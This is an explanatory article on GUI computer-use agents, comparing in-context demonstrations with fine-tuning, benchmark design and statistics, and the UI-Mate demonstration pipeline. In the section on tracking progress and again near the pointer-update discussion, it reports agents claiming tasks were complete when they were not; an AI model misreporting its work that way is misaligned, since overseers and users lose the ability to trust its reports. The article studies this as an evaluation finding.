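# Can LLM agents learn unseen GUI tasks from demonstrations instead of fine-tuning?

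## How GUI agents work, and two ways to teach them a task

A GUI agent is a language model that operates software through the windows, menus and buttons of its graphical user interface, as a person would. The model receives a picture of the screen and responds with clicks, keystrokes and scrolls. Companies build these agents for work that has no convenient programming interface, such as filling in web forms or copying figures from a spreadsheet into a customer database. Eventually an agent encounters an application or task that its training did not cover. Its builder can then either add a demonstration (a recorded example of the task) to the model's input while it runs, or train the model further, which changes its internal parameters (the weights). How far demonstrations can replace further training is an empirical question.

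### One turn of the loop

Suppose a user types, "Set up a team meeting every second Tuesday at 10:00, starting next week." A surrounding program, called the harness, takes a screenshot of the calendar application and sends it to the model with the instruction. The model writes a line or two of reasoning (the week view is open, so the next step is to create a new event) and then an action, which is a left click 88 pixels from the left edge and 172 from the top, where the "Create" button is. The harness performs the click and takes a new screenshot, which shows an empty event form. Over the next turns, the model types a title, opens a drop-down menu labelled "Does not repeat", selects "Custom", "every 2 weeks" and "Tuesday", and clicks "Save". After perhaps a dozen turns, the meeting is in the calendar, and the model issues a final action that ends the run.

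The Tencent Hy Frontier Team (2026), in *UI-Mate*, a report on an open-weight GUI agent of that name, writes such a turn as a draw from a probability distribution. In slightly simplified notation:

response ~ P( · | instruction, history, screenshot; θ)

Here θ stands for the weights, and the response contains both the reasoning and the action. The history is a limited window of recent turns, so the input does not grow with the length of the task. In some of the team's longest runs, the 27-billion-parameter version of the agent kept the text of up to 40 recent steps but only the five latest screenshots. A response may also contain several actions, such as clicking a field, typing and pressing Tab, which run in sequence with no new screenshot between them. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 3.83 logged actions per turn in the same team's tests. Batching actions saves time, but if the first click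 opens the wrong dialog, the remaining actions run in that dialog.

A run ends when the model issues its final action or reaches its step limit. In a benchmark, a separate program called a verifier then checks the state of the computer, for example whether the calendar holds the right event, and returns success or failure.

Often the screenshot is the model's only view of the software. Artificial Analysis' *Browser-based office work for AI agents is solved* (2026) tested models on editing real files in Excel, Word and PowerPoint for the web. The models received screenshots but not the documents' text, the files or the accessibility tree (the structured list of on-screen elements that exists mainly for screen readers). In one illustrative task, the agent has to fill in a missing total in a small spreadsheet. It clicks the cell at its pixel coordinates, types 200, presses Enter and finishes.

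### Procedure, grounding and progress

Even the calendar task can go wrong for different reasons. One is that the model may not know the procedure. The opening screen doesn't show that the options for repeating an event are under "Does not repeat", or that a fortnightly meeting needs the "Custom" entry. A person new to the program would find this out by trying different menus, and a model can do the same, but it will take extra turns, some of them wrong.

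Besides knowing what to press, the model must turn "the Save button" into a point on the screen, which is called grounding. This is hard in dense professional software, where a target may be a few pixels wide and sit among dozens of similar icons. *OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduced what became the standard test of desktop agents, and the best model at the time completed 12.24% of the tasks. Xie and colleagues traced its failures mainly to grounding and to missing "operational knowledge", or knowledge of procedures.

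Grounding has improved a lot since. On ScreenSpot-Pro, a test of locating elements in high-resolution screenshots of professional software, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 92.7% for that model and 76.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Artificial Analysis found that five leading models lost no points to errors in clicking, typing or saving. Misreading values on the screen accounted for between 48% and 100% of the points lost by each of the seven models it audited. Dong (2026), in *OSWorld-Pro*, still counts click mistakes among the important failures of current agents. Grounding errors probably matter more for small models and unusual interfaces than for the strongest models working in Excel.

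The agent must also track which steps it has finished, whether each one took effect, and what remains. This gets harder as a task gets longer, since early screenshots drop out of the history. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Qian, 2026) audited 150 runs that five benchmarks had scored as failures. Among the genuine failures, agents made more errors in planning and in checking their own work than in execution and grounding. *UI-Mate* describes typical cases from its office tasks, in which an agent does nearly everything but leaves one field unwritten or omits the last notification. Agents are also poor at noticing such gaps. In the Artificial Analysis test, of 400 attempts that lost points, 349 ended with the agent reporting that the work was done and mentioning no limitation.

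A demonstration should help with some of these weaknesses more than others. It shows the procedure directly, and it can serve as a checklist for progress. It can help much less with grounding, because a button may have moved since the demonstration was recorded.

### Changing the input or changing the weights

The notation above makes the difference between the two methods easy to state. In-context learning adds the demonstration to the input:

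response ~ P( · | instruction, history, screenshot, demonstration; θ)

Fine-tuning leaves the input as it was and replaces θ with new weights θ′.

In-context learning works because large language models acquire a general ability during their original training to continue patterns in their input. OpenAI's researchers made the effect widely known with GPT-3 in 2020, using a handful of worked examples in plain text. For a GUI agent, the example is a record of clicks and screens, or a written summary of one. The effect lasts only while the example stays in the input. A builder can therefore add, correct or delete a demonstration in minutes, but the model has to process it again in every run, and it takes up room that the history could use.

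Fine-tuning makes a lasting change to the model's weights, so the agent carries what it has learned into every later task, including those where it does not apply. The builder needs data, computing time, and either access to the weights or a vendor that sells training as a service. A builder can also combine the two methods by fine-tuning a model to make better use of demonstrations.

**Imitation training** is the simplest form of fine-tuning. Each turn of a successful recording becomes one training example, with the instruction, history and screenshot as input and the recorded response as the target. Training adjusts the weights to make that response more probable, by minimising the average of −log P(next token) over its tokens (words or fragments of words). The recordings may come from people or from other agents. Human recordings contain actions but no reasoning, so the *UI-Mate* team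 had a second model write the missing reasoning and kept the human's actions unchanged. The weakness of imitation is that clean recordings show few mistakes. If nobody in the data picked the wrong date and then fixed it, the agent gets no practice at correcting that mistake.

**Reinforcement learning** provides that practice. The agent attempts tasks in running software, a verifier scores the results, and training makes responses from successful attempts more likely and those from failed attempts less likely. *UI-Mate* uses a version in which the agent attempts the same task several times with the same weights, and training compares each attempt's score with the others in the group. The agent therefore learns nothing from a group in which all attempts succeed or all fail.

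How the average is calculated matters because failed attempts tend to be long. Suppose two attempts succeed in 10 turns each and two fail after 30 turns each. Scoring success as 1 and failure as 0 gives an average of 0.5. Subtracting that average from each score gives every turn of a success +0.5 and every turn of a failure −0.5. The failures contribute 60 turns and the successes only 20, so training discourages the failed turns three times as much in total as it encourages the successful ones. The team instead weights the average by turns, which gives 20/80 = 0.25. Successful turns then get +0.75 and failed ones −0.25, so the positive and negative totals are both 15.

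This kind of training requires software that a program can reset repeatedly and a verifier that checks the right thing. Such a verifier is hard to build. In an audit, about 18% of the team's automatically built verifiers did not match their instructions, even after a first round of consistency checks. Anyone who wants to train an agent this way on an in-house tool has to build both a resettable copy of the tool and a verifier.

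**LoRA** (low-rank adaptation) reduces the computing resources needed for either kind of training. A language model's weights are stored in large matrices. In 2021, Microsoft researchers proposed freezing each matrix W and training only a small addition to it, the product of two thin matrices B and A, so that the model computes with W + BA. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has about 16.8 million frozen numbers. With an inner dimension of 16, B and A together have about 131,000, or 0.8% as many. Because the additions fit in a small file, a builder can keep one file for each application and swap them. LoRA is still fine-tuning, since it changes the weights the model computes with, and it still needs examples or a verifier.

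### Why training does not reach every task

Training an agent on every application is impractical because there are too many and they change too often. A redesign of the calendar's event form, for example, can make last year's recordings misleading. Data collection also favours tasks that are easy to set up, as *UI-Mate* points out, so there are many recordings of short tasks in single applications but few of long workflows that carry information across several programs.

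More data of the same kind would not help with a company's internal software, such as an expenses tool or booking system, because public datasets include neither the software nor the conventions of the people who use it. In the calendar example, meeting titles may have to start with a project code, and somebody may have to reserve the room in a separate program. The instruction "set up the fortnightly team meeting" mentions neither requirement. The user could spell them out, but *UI-Mate* observes that this can take as much effort as the task itself. Otherwise the agent has to guess, perhaps differently on each run, so the same request may work once and fail later.

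The missing knowledge is partly about the tool and partly about the user. A strong model may work out an unfamiliar tool by exploring it, but it can't infer which project code an office puts in its titles unless the answer is somewhere on the screen. A recording can show both, and making one only requires someone to do the job once more.

Showing a computer a task once and having it repeat the steps is a much older idea. A macro records clicks and keystrokes and plays them back. Robotic process automation (RPA), the commercial version, adds scheduling, conditional rules and more reliable ways of finding a button, such as by its internal name instead of its position. For high-volume work on a screen that never changes, RPA is still hard to beat because it is cheap, fast and does the same thing every time. It breaks when the screen changes. If an update moves a menu or an unexpected pop-up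 covers the form, the script keeps clicking or stops, because it contains the steps but not their purpose. A GUI agent chooses each action from the live screenshot, so it can treat a recording as guidance and depart from it. UiPath, one of the largest RPA vendors, has an agent built on Claude Opus 4.5 that scores 67.1% in the official results reproduced in Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard*.

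### How capable the agents are now

Those results come from OSWorld-Verified, the repaired version of Xie and colleagues' benchmark, which its maintainers released in July 2025. It has 369 tasks on a real desktop, or 361 without those that need Google Drive. The score is the share of tasks that end in the required state. Yutori has a copy of the official list, and two trackers, Steel.dev's *OSWorld* and LLM Reference's *OSWorld-Verified*, collect figures that developers publish.

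| System | OSWorld-Verified (%) | Source and date |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence-Indeed Agent (can also run code) | 90.2 | Yutori, July 2026 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 86.1 | Steel.dev, October 2026 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 86.0 | Yutori, August 2026 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 83.4 | *UI-Mate*, August 2026 |
| Nex-N2.5-Pro | 82.2 | LLM Reference, October 2026 |
| GPT-5.5 | 78.7 | *UI-Mate*, August 2026 |
| UI-Mate-27B | 77.0 | *UI-Mate*, August 2026 |
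| Humans, on the original tasks | 72.4 | Xie and colleagues, 2024 |

Score differences of a point or two mean little. Claude Fable 5 scored 86.0% in a single run on the official list and averaged 85.0% over five runs by Anthropic. Some of the remaining failures are also grading errors, since Qian's audit found that 15.3% of the "fail" verdicts were wrong.

Most of the leading developers' newest models instead have scores on OSWorld 2.0, a harder successor. It has 108 tasks that take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists scores on a subset of version 2.1 that runs without internet access: 89.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, 87.2% for Claude Opus 5.5, 81.5% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 79.5% for GPT-6 Astra. These scores include partial credit for each checkpoint met, so they can't be compared with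 those in the table above. The share of tasks completed in full is much lower. Steel.dev lists the earlier Claude Fable 5.1 at 77.9% with partial credit and 41.7% without it, on a modified version of the 2.0 tasks.

Agents have little room to improve on short tasks in familiar programs. Three models scored 98% on Artificial Analysis's 52 office tasks. But Excel and Word have decades of manuals and forum posts written about them, as do Chrome and LibreOffice, which many OSWorld tasks use, and any large model has trained on much of that text. A high score on these programs is therefore weak evidence that a model can use an expenses tool that exists in only one company.

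## Setting up a fair test: what counts as unseen and what counts as untrained

A test result is hard to interpret unless the researchers define "unseen software" and "learning from demonstrations," because both terms are used loosely. "Unseen software" can mean anything from a new date in a form the agent has filled in many times to an operating system it has never used. Many systems described as learning from demonstrations also contain a model trained for the job.

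### Degrees of novelty

A test task differs least from training when only its values are new. For example, an agent trained to set up a meeting every second Tuesday might be tested on setting one up for every third Friday. Agents that train on AndroidWorld, the most widely used live test of phone agents, are tested in this way when they are evaluated on it. *Adaptive Milestone Reward for GUI Agents* (2026) explains that its 116 tasks in 20 apps are templates with details filled in by a random seed. A new seed changes the names and dates but not the procedure.

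A new task in a known application is a harder test. For example, an agent that has only created meetings might have to cancel one occurrence of a repeating meeting. The program's interface is familiar, but the agent has to work out the steps.

In a changed-layout test, the task and program stay the same but the screen looks different. B-MoCA, the test in *Benchmarking Mobile Device Control Agents across Diverse Configurations* (2024), randomises icon positions, font size, wallpaper, language and device type. Deskif-Bench, from *A Decade in a Day* (2026), runs the same tasks on successive releases of six desktop programs, including Blender and FreeCAD. Its checker inspects the file the agent saves, so it works on every release even when menus move. Layouts also differ between users of the same release because each user's own records fill the screen. *Can Agents Work for Everyone?* (2026) tests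 agents on this variation.

A task can also be unseen because the application is new, such as scheduling the same meeting in a different calendar program. In *Same Tasks, Different Apps*, Tran, Koh and colleagues (2026) changed only the app, keeping the goal and success condition fixed, with 100 task templates across 52 Android apps. Eleven agents working from the instruction alone averaged 38.7% on AndroidWorld's original apps and 27.3% on other apps of the same kind.

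The largest step is a new platform, such as moving from a phone to a desktop or from Linux to Windows. File dialogs, window controls and shortcuts change, and sometimes the available actions do too. *UI-Mate* uses a Windows benchmark, WindowsAgentArena, to test this. Such a benchmark tests a new platform only if the training data contained no recordings from that platform.

The gain from training can shrink a lot as test tasks differ more from the training tasks. *Generalization in Online Reinforcement Learning for Mobile Agents* (Gu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested a trained agent separately on unseen instances, templates and applications. *CoAdapt-GUI* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026), which builds on that work, reports that the agent's gain was 26.1 percentage points on new instances and 8.3 on new applications. A paper could call either figure "generalisation to unseen tasks". Terms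 such as "out-of-domain" don't specify how different the test tasks are either. In *MobileForge* (2026), the term refers to a second benchmark on the same platform, Android.

The order is only a rough guide to difficulty, because some new apps follow familiar conventions and others don't. In the tests by Tran and colleagues, an agent's success rate typically had a standard deviation of 20 to 37 points across new apps. A radical redesign of a known program could easily be harder than a new app with a conventional interface.

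When an agent learns from a demonstration, the test task can be new relative to the model's training, the demonstration, or both. A demonstration of the test task itself may show the agent a program that its training never covered, but it also shows the whole solution, so success means the agent can follow an example. Testing whether the agent can apply a procedure to a different task requires a demonstration of a related task. A claim of success is therefore useful only if it includes how much the test task differed from both the training data and the demonstration.

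### Secret training data

A team that controls its training data can keep the test separate from it. Guo and colleagues trained on 12 apps and tested on 13 others. In those 13 apps, the agent practised on 60 task templates and was tested on 35 different ones.

Nobody outside the developer can check what a closed model was trained on. Besides manuals and forum posts, the training data may include the benchmark's own tasks and recorded solutions to them. Downloadable weights don't help much, because many developers publish them without the training data.

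A drop in score on different apps is only weak, indirect evidence that a model was familiar with the original ones. When Tran and colleagues moved AndroidWorld's tasks to different apps, the closed model Gemini-3.1-Pro lost 29.0 points, one of the largest drops among their 13 agents. Familiarity with AndroidWorld's apps would explain the drop, but so would harder new apps. The team checked that a person could finish every task in every app, but that doesn't show that the apps are equally difficult.

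Prior knowledge will usually make a demonstration look less useful, since the demonstration repeats information the model already has. In the extreme case, the test leaves no room for improvement. *Do Multi-Agents Dream of Electric Screens?* (2026) reports a system that scores 100% on AndroidWorld, which no demonstration can raise. Undisclosed training data mainly undermine the claim that the software was unseen. The best remedy is to test on software that the model's developer could not have collected, such as an in-house tool or a program written for the test after the model's release.

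### Where training hides

Earlier training is most often hidden in the base model. The agent in *MobileRL* (2025) learned from about 121,000 recorded steps and then practised on AndroidWorld and another phone benchmark, with 2,000 training tasks from AndroidWorld alone. *MobileRL* openly reports this practice and tests the agent on AndroidWorld's 116 tasks. But if someone else added a library of demonstrations to such a model and reported an AndroidWorld score "without fine-tuning", that score would include the effects of all the earlier practice. A "zero-shot" label doesn't rule out earlier training either, since *LearnAct* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) uses it for open models already tuned on its benchmark's training tasks.

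Even if the model that operates the GUI is not fine-tuned, the system may include other trained components, such as a retriever that picks a demonstration or a model that turns recordings into written guidelines. If any of these components were trained on tasks from the test applications, those applications don't count as unseen for the system as a whole.

The acting model may also have been trained to use demonstrations. *UI-Mate* trained its agent on examples in which the demonstrated workflow matched the screen, partly matched it, or was unrelated to it, so the agent learned when to follow the workflow and when to ignore it. Its gain from a demonstration therefore also reflects that training, and a model without it might gain less from the same recording.

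A method that leaves the model's weights unchanged can still need extensive practice. In one configuration, Guo and colleagues improved only the written guidance in the model's input, but to do so they let the agent make up to 160 scored attempts in each new app. These attempts require a resettable copy of the app and a verifier, as reinforcement learning does.

These practices are acceptable if the version without demonstrations gets the same preparation. Otherwise, the measured benefit of the demonstration includes the effect of the training.

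### Four cells and two controls

Four measurements separate the effects:

| | No demonstration | With demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| **Untuned model** | Starting ability | Adds the demonstration only |
| **Tuned model** | Adds the tuning only | Adds both |

The top row shows how much a demonstration helps the untuned model, and the left column shows how much tuning helps without a demonstration. The bottom row shows whether a demonstration still helps after tuning. If a demonstration adds 15 points to the untuned model's score and 5 to the tuned model's, the gains from the two methods overlap by 10 points, perhaps because both supply the same procedure. Both cells in the tuned row must use the same weights.

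Everything except the demonstration has to stay fixed, including the instruction, the starting state of the computer, the step budget and the checker. *UI-Mate*'s paired comparison does this for a single model. On 33 office tasks, its agent averaged 216 steps with a demonstration and 173 without, because the unaided agent often stopped with part of the work undone. A step budget of 180 would have cut off many of the better runs. The harness must also stay the same, because changing a model's interface to the computer can lower its score. *Harness Tax for GUI Agents* (2026) documents this effect for Qwen3.8 Flash Next.

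Few papers test an agent with and without demonstrations, both before and after tuning. *SEE* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does, but its "success rate" counts single actions. Guo and colleagues come close, but they use guidance from the agent's own attempts instead of demonstrations. On 105 test episodes, the success rate was 38.6% with neither guidance nor tuning, 40.0% with tuning, 48.1% with guidance and 52.9% with both. The effect of tuning alone depends on which untuned score is the baseline. Compared with 38.6%, tuning seems to add 1.4 points. But the paper also describes the tuned agent as keeping its initial written guidance from other apps, and the untuned agent with that guidance scored 43.3%. If that is the right comparison, tuning lowered the score by 3.3 points.

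The four cells can show that a demonstration helped, but not why. Researchers often omit one control, a random demonstration, which keeps the extra text and images but removes the match to the task. Liu and colleagues included it and found that Gemini-1.5-Pro chose the right action 19.3% of the time without demonstrations, 41.6% with randomly selected ones and 51.7% with ones retrieved for the task. Random demonstrations therefore produced more than two thirds of the gain. They may have helped by showing the model how to write an action in the required format, which is much less than learning a procedure.

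The other control gives the agent the same information as a written tip, such as "The repeat options are under 'Does not repeat'; choose 'Custom'." If the tip works as well as the recording, the screenshots add nothing. Tran and colleagues tested something weaker, a list of sub-goals that a model wrote from the instruction without seeing the app. It raised success by 3.2 points in five categories of app and lowered it by 3.5 points in the other five, so the agents apparently did not lack general advice about what to do. A proper tip would also include what the recording reveals about the particular program.

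### Three ways to score an agent

**Step accuracy** is the share of actions that match a recorded reference. The tester shows the model a screenshot from the recording, compares its action with the recorded one, and moves on to the next screenshot whatever the model did. The software in the recording doesn't have to run, so the test needs few resources and is repeatable.

The matching rules can be generous. Liu and colleagues accept a click if its distance from the recorded point is within 14% of the screen's width. On a phone 1,080 pixels wide, that is 151 pixels, and each day in a seven-column month view is about 154 pixels wide, so a tap on the near half of an adjacent day would pass. They accept typed text if its F1 score, which measures overlap with the reference, exceeds 0.5. If the score counts shared words, "Budget review Thursday" would pass for "Budget review Tuesday".

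The rules can also be too strict, because they mark a keyboard shortcut as wrong if the person in the recording used the menu. The next screenshot always comes from a successful run, so the agent never has to deal with its own mistakes. *OpenMobile* (2026) uses only live benchmarks for this reason.

The OSWorld scores measure task success rate, which counts any valid route to the required end state as a success. An agent that omits only a final notification scores zero, the same as one that never opened the program.

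**Progress score** gives partial credit. If checkpoint *i* has weight *wᵢ* and the agent earns a score *cᵢ* between 0 and 1 on it, then

progress = Σ *wᵢcᵢ* / Σ *wᵢ*

If creating the calendar event has weight 2, the correct repeat rule weight 2 and the room booking weight 1, an agent that does everything but book the room has a progress score of 4/5, or 80%, but a task success of 0. *UI-Mate* reports that its 27-billion-parameter agent had a progress score of 76.9% and a success rate of 41.0% on the 100 office tasks of its benchmark, OSWorkerBench. Progress scores also depend on who chose the weights and on whether the checker gives credit for things that were already true at the start. *UI-Mate* tested its checkers on untouched computers to make sure that the score was 0.

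### How errors compound

If each step succeeds independently with probability *p*, an agent completes a task of *n* steps with probability *pⁿ*. Tasks in the benchmark by Liu and colleagues average about 13 steps. At that length, an agent would complete 0.95¹³ ≈ 51% of tasks with 95% step accuracy and 0.98¹³ ≈ 77% with 98%. Because a three-point gain in step accuracy raises task success by 26 points, a demonstration that corrects only a few steps could raise task success substantially.

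However, the formula predicts real results poorly. With demonstrations, the same team's tuned UI-TARS agent had a step accuracy of 82.8%. Over 14 steps, roughly the average in their live test, the formula predicts about 7% success, but the agent achieved 32.8%. The step accuracy and the success rate come from different tasks, which may explain part of the gap, though there are good reasons to expect a gap anyway.

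Agents can recover from some of their errors. If an agent notices and repairs half of them, an error rate of 5% per step effectively falls to 2.5%, and the success rate over 13 steps rises from 51% to about 72%. Some apparent errors are also just different ways of completing the task. In *RealGUINoise* (2026), disturbances to the interface substantially changed the agents' paths even when they still completed the task. A step-by-step comparison would count many of those detours as mistakes.

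Overall success also depends on how difficulty is distributed. Suppose 12 of the 13 steps always work and one works 35% of the time. The average step accuracy is still 95%, but the agent finishes only 35% of its attempts. Uneven difficulty between tasks raises overall success instead. If half the tasks have 100% step accuracy and the other half 90%, the average is again 95%, but overall success is about 63%. One error can also cause more errors, when a wrong click leads to a screen the agent can't interpret.

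A gain in step accuracy is therefore a reason to run a live test but cannot replace one. Liu and colleagues left Gemini-1.5-Pro out of their live test, despite its 32-point gain, because it completed few tasks in preliminary trials.

### How large a gain has to be

The following numbers are invented. A team tests an agent on 33 office tasks, once per task in each cell, and counts the tasks it completes:

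| Invented results | No demonstration | With demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| Untuned model | 9 of 33 (27.3%) | 14 of 33 (42.4%) |
| Tuned model | 16 of 33 (48.5%) | 19 of 33 (57.6%) |

A success rate *p* on *n* tasks has a standard error of √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). For the untuned model without a demonstration, this is √(0.273 × 0.727/33), or 7.8 points. For each of the other cells, it is about 8.6 or 8.7 points.

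With the demonstration, the untuned model completes five more tasks, a gain of 15.2 points. If the two conditions had used different tasks, the standard error of that gain would be √(7.8² + 8.6²) ≈ 11.6 points. The 95% confidence interval (±1.96 standard errors) would run from about −7.5 to +37.9 points, so the data would be compatible with anything from slight harm to a very large benefit.

Using the same tasks in both cells helps because easy and hard tasks cancel out, and only the tasks whose outcome changed carry information. If the demonstration rescued six failures and spoiled one success, the standard error would fall to √(6 + 1 − 5²/33)/33, or 7.6 points. With so few changes, an exact test is safer. McNemar's exact test gives the probability that seven tosses of a fair coin would split 6–1 or more unevenly, which is 12.5%, well above the conventional 5% threshold. If no successes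 were spoiled, five rescues would give 6.3% and six would give 3.1%. With one run per task, a gain must therefore be at least six tasks out of 33, or 18 points, to pass.

The comparison between rows is even weaker, and it doesn't establish that tuning makes demonstrations less useful. With the demonstration, the untuned model completed five more tasks and the tuned model completed three more. That difference is 6 points, with a standard error of about 17 if the cells are independent. Pairing would reduce the standard error, but not enough to make a 6-point difference significant.

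The same agent can pass a task on one run and fail it on the next. Averaging over repeated runs smooths out this variation but doesn't make 33 tasks any more representative of office work. If repeated results on a task have a correlation of 0.5, the 99 results from three runs of each task carry only as much information as about 50 separate tasks. *DeltaScience* (2026), a benchmark of 65 scientific tasks, accounts for variation between runs and the choice of tasks separately. It estimates run-to-run variance from five trials per task, then resamples the tasks 5,000 times, keeping all the agents' results on each task together.

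Many reported margins cover only the variation between runs and leave out the uncertainty from testing on a small sample of tasks. Guo and colleagues report 45.0% ± 1.86 for their best agent on 48 test tasks, where 1.86 is the standard deviation over five runs. The standard error from sampling 48 tasks is about 7 points. The agent beat tuning alone by 7.5 points, or fewer than four tasks, and the figure for tuning alone came from an earlier paper.

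Even on large benchmarks, smaller gains are hard to distinguish from run-to-run variation. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that improvements of 2 to 3 points fall within single-run variation. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) calculates that detecting a 1-point improvement takes 36 runs per agent at the typical variation in its experiments, though a 10-point improvement may need very few. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) compared coding agents and found that for four of six models, the gap between the best and worst agents' three-run averages was about as large as the spread among one agent's runs.

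Treating related runs as independent can make a gain look more certain than it is. Tran and colleagues found a 3.2-point gain from sub-goals in five categories, with a *p*-value below 0.001 if every pair of runs counts as independent. When they resampled whole groups of runs by the same agent in the same app, the interval was 0.3 to 6.1 points, which only just excludes zero.

A progress score can detect an effect with fewer tasks because it counts improvements that fall short of completion. Demonstrations raised *UI-Mate*'s average progress on 28 of 33 tasks, a split that fair coin tosses would produce less than once in 10,000 tries.

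No standard error formula corrects for choosing tasks by their results. One of the same team's test sets consists of 30 tasks that the agent had failed without a demonstration but that a stronger agent could solve. In the five new runs without a demonstration, the agent averaged 40.3% on those tasks, probably in part because some of the original failures were bad luck. The comparison is still fair if both conditions use new runs, as the averages suggest they did. But the set excludes tasks the agent had already completed, where a demonstration can help little and may hurt, so the average gain will overstate the gain on ordinary work.

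## Turning a recording into guidance for a live run

A raw recording of a GUI task consists of screenshots and a log of mouse and keyboard events. That is enough for a macro, but an agent using the recording as guidance also needs to know what each click was for, how to tell when a stage of the task is complete, and which stage it has reached. The log doesn't contain this information, so a second model usually infers it before the run and writes it down as text.

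### Why the guidance is text

In 2024, models were bad at inferring a procedure from screenshots, although giving the agent the screenshots would be the simpler approach. *VideoGUI* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark built from instructional videos for programs such as Photoshop and Premiere Pro, with 86 full tasks that average 22.7 actions. In the main planning test, a model saw a preview of the finished result, such as a transition between two video clips, and had to list the stages of work that would produce it. Another model graded each plan from 0 to 5. GPT-4o, the best model overall, averaged 0.86 with the preview alone, 2.68 with a written description alone, and 2.46 with both, so adding the preview to the description made its plans slightly worse.

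Those scores are only indirect evidence, because a preview of a finished effect is not a recording of clicks. In a closer test from the same benchmark, the model saw one screenshot from before a subtask and one from after it, and had to reconstruct the actions in between, of which there were 5.6 on average. GPT-4o scored 1.78 on this test, compared with 2.45 when it worked from a written description of the subtask. *Instruction Agent* (Li, Hultquist and colleagues, 2025), which describes a Microsoft system that turns recordings into written instructions, cites two 2025 papers as also finding that putting expert demonstrations directly into a model's input was ineffective.

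Current models read screenshots far better than GPT-4o did, so the old scores are weak evidence of what current models could infer from a recording. However, recordings can still be too long to process as screenshots. One recording in *UI-Mate* has 323 actions. At the report's estimate of 1,800 tokens per screenshot, one image per action would take about 580,000 tokens, but the agent's context window (the most text and images it can process at once) holds 128,000. Written descriptions of the actions take a small fraction of the tokens that screenshots do.

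### From clicks to descriptions

DemoCUA, the part of UI-Mate that handles demonstrations, starts from a recording of every mouse and keyboard action, with screenshots before and after each one to show what the person acted on and what changed. A vision-language model (a language model that also takes images) then annotates each action with the state of the screen, the person's intent, the action itself, and the visual cues that identify its target. In the calendar example, a click at (88, 172) might become "Click 'Create', the button at the top left, to open a new event form."

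The recorder in *ShowUI-Aloha* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) captures video at 30 frames per second and a timestamped log of inputs. The log is noisy because typing one word produces a press and a release for every letter. A parser merges these into a single typing action, joins each press, movement and release of the mouse into a drag, and removes the stray single clicks that precede a double click. The software then draws a translucent red X where the person clicked and gives a vision-language model a close-up and the full screen. For each action, the model writes what is visible, what the person probably intended, what they did, and what should happen next.

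Li and colleagues' system also marks the click on the screenshot before a model describes it. They point out that most online tutorial videos won't work as input because they lack a record of clicks and keystrokes aligned exactly with the frames. Someone therefore has to record the task with suitable software, even if a good video of it already exists.

DemoCUA also groups the described actions into a few subtasks. UI-Mate's desktop app lets the user correct the resulting workflow before an agent runs it.

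### What the agent sees at each turn

In symbols close to those of *UI-Mate*, a demonstration *d* is an ordered list of *N* subtasks:

*d* = (*s*₁, *s*₂, …, *s*_N), where *sₙ* = (*goalₙ*, *criterionₙ*, *stepsₙ*)

The goal is a short phrase, such as "make the event repeat every two weeks". The criterion is something the agent can check on the screen, such as "the form shows 'Every 2 weeks on Tuesday'". The steps are the action descriptions in order, with visual cues but no pixel coordinates, so the agent has to find each target on the live screen and can't just replay the step.

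A pointer *k* keeps track of the current subtask. At turn *t*, when the pointer is at *k* = *kₜ*, the harness shows the agent this view of the demonstration:

*viewₜ* = (*goal*₁, …, *goal*_N ; *criterion_k*, *steps_k*)

The agent sees all the goals in a checklist, each marked done, current or still to do, but it sees the criterion and steps for only the current subtask. *UI-Mate* explains that showing the whole demonstration at once could confuse the model about its progress and lead it to follow steps from later stages. The paper gives no figures for this effect.

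The model receives the view along with the instruction, history and screenshot. If no useful demonstration exists, the view is empty and the agent works from the instruction as usual.

The agent moves the pointer itself. When the screenshot meets the criterion, it issues a special action that reports the subtask complete:

*kₜ*₊₁ = min(*kₜ* + 1, *N*) if the agent reports the subtask complete

*kₜ*₊₁ = *kₜ* otherwise

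The pointer therefore depends on what the agent has achieved, so a subtask that took the person 10 clicks can take the agent 3 or 30. The "min" stops the pointer from moving past the last subtask.

The steps are only advice. They may omit an action the live screen requires or mention a button that isn't there, and the agent should then go by the live screen. The harness doesn't enforce this rule, so how reliably the agent follows it depends on its prompt and training.

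The pointer update also has a weakness in that it cannot move back. If the agent wrongly reports a subtask complete, the detailed steps for that subtask disappear from the input and the checklist shows the goal as done. The agent can still notice the mistake on the screen, but the demonstration no longer helps fix it. This could matter in practice because agents often report unfinished work as finished.

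Updating the view also takes computing time. The view sits near the start of the input, so each time the subtask changes, the server has to reprocess everything after the view. In a timed run of the app, processing the input took about three quarters of the time of each model call.

### A worked example: making a game character shoot

The most detailed example in *UI-Mate* uses Godot, a free program for making video games. The agent has to extend a simple game so that its character, a fox, fires a bullet about once a second while standing still and stops firing while it moves. The bullets should fly to the right and vanish after about three seconds. A checker runs 15 checks on the saved project.

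The person's 323 actions become seven subtasks. In the first four, the person creates the bullet, writes a script that moves it, sets its speed, and gives the fox a timer that goes off every second. In the fifth, they write the code that produces a new bullet whenever the timer goes off and set which bullet the fox uses. In a later subtask, they handle details such as placing new bullets at the muzzle of the fox's gun.

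At turn 105 of one run, the agent is on the fifth subtask. The harness has condensed turns 1 to 64 into a short summary. The agent's responses from the next 40 turns are still in the input word for word, but only the five latest screenshots remain. The view has four goals marked done and the fifth marked current, followed by 72 steps for that subtask. Some of them, slightly shortened, are:

- Click inside the function that the timer calls.
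- Scroll up to the list of variables.
- Declare a variable for the bullet.
- Mark the variable with "@export" so that it appears in the Inspector, Godot's panel of settings.
- Finish the line of code that adds the new bullet to the game.
- Select the player in the scene tree to reach its Inspector.

The criterion requires that the script contain the variable and the firing code, and that the Inspector show the bullet's file next to "Bullet Scene". If the live screenshot shows that the variable already exists, the agent can skip the steps that declare it. Once the screen meets the criterion, the agent reports the subtask complete, the pointer moves from 5 to 6, and the next set of steps replaces these 72.

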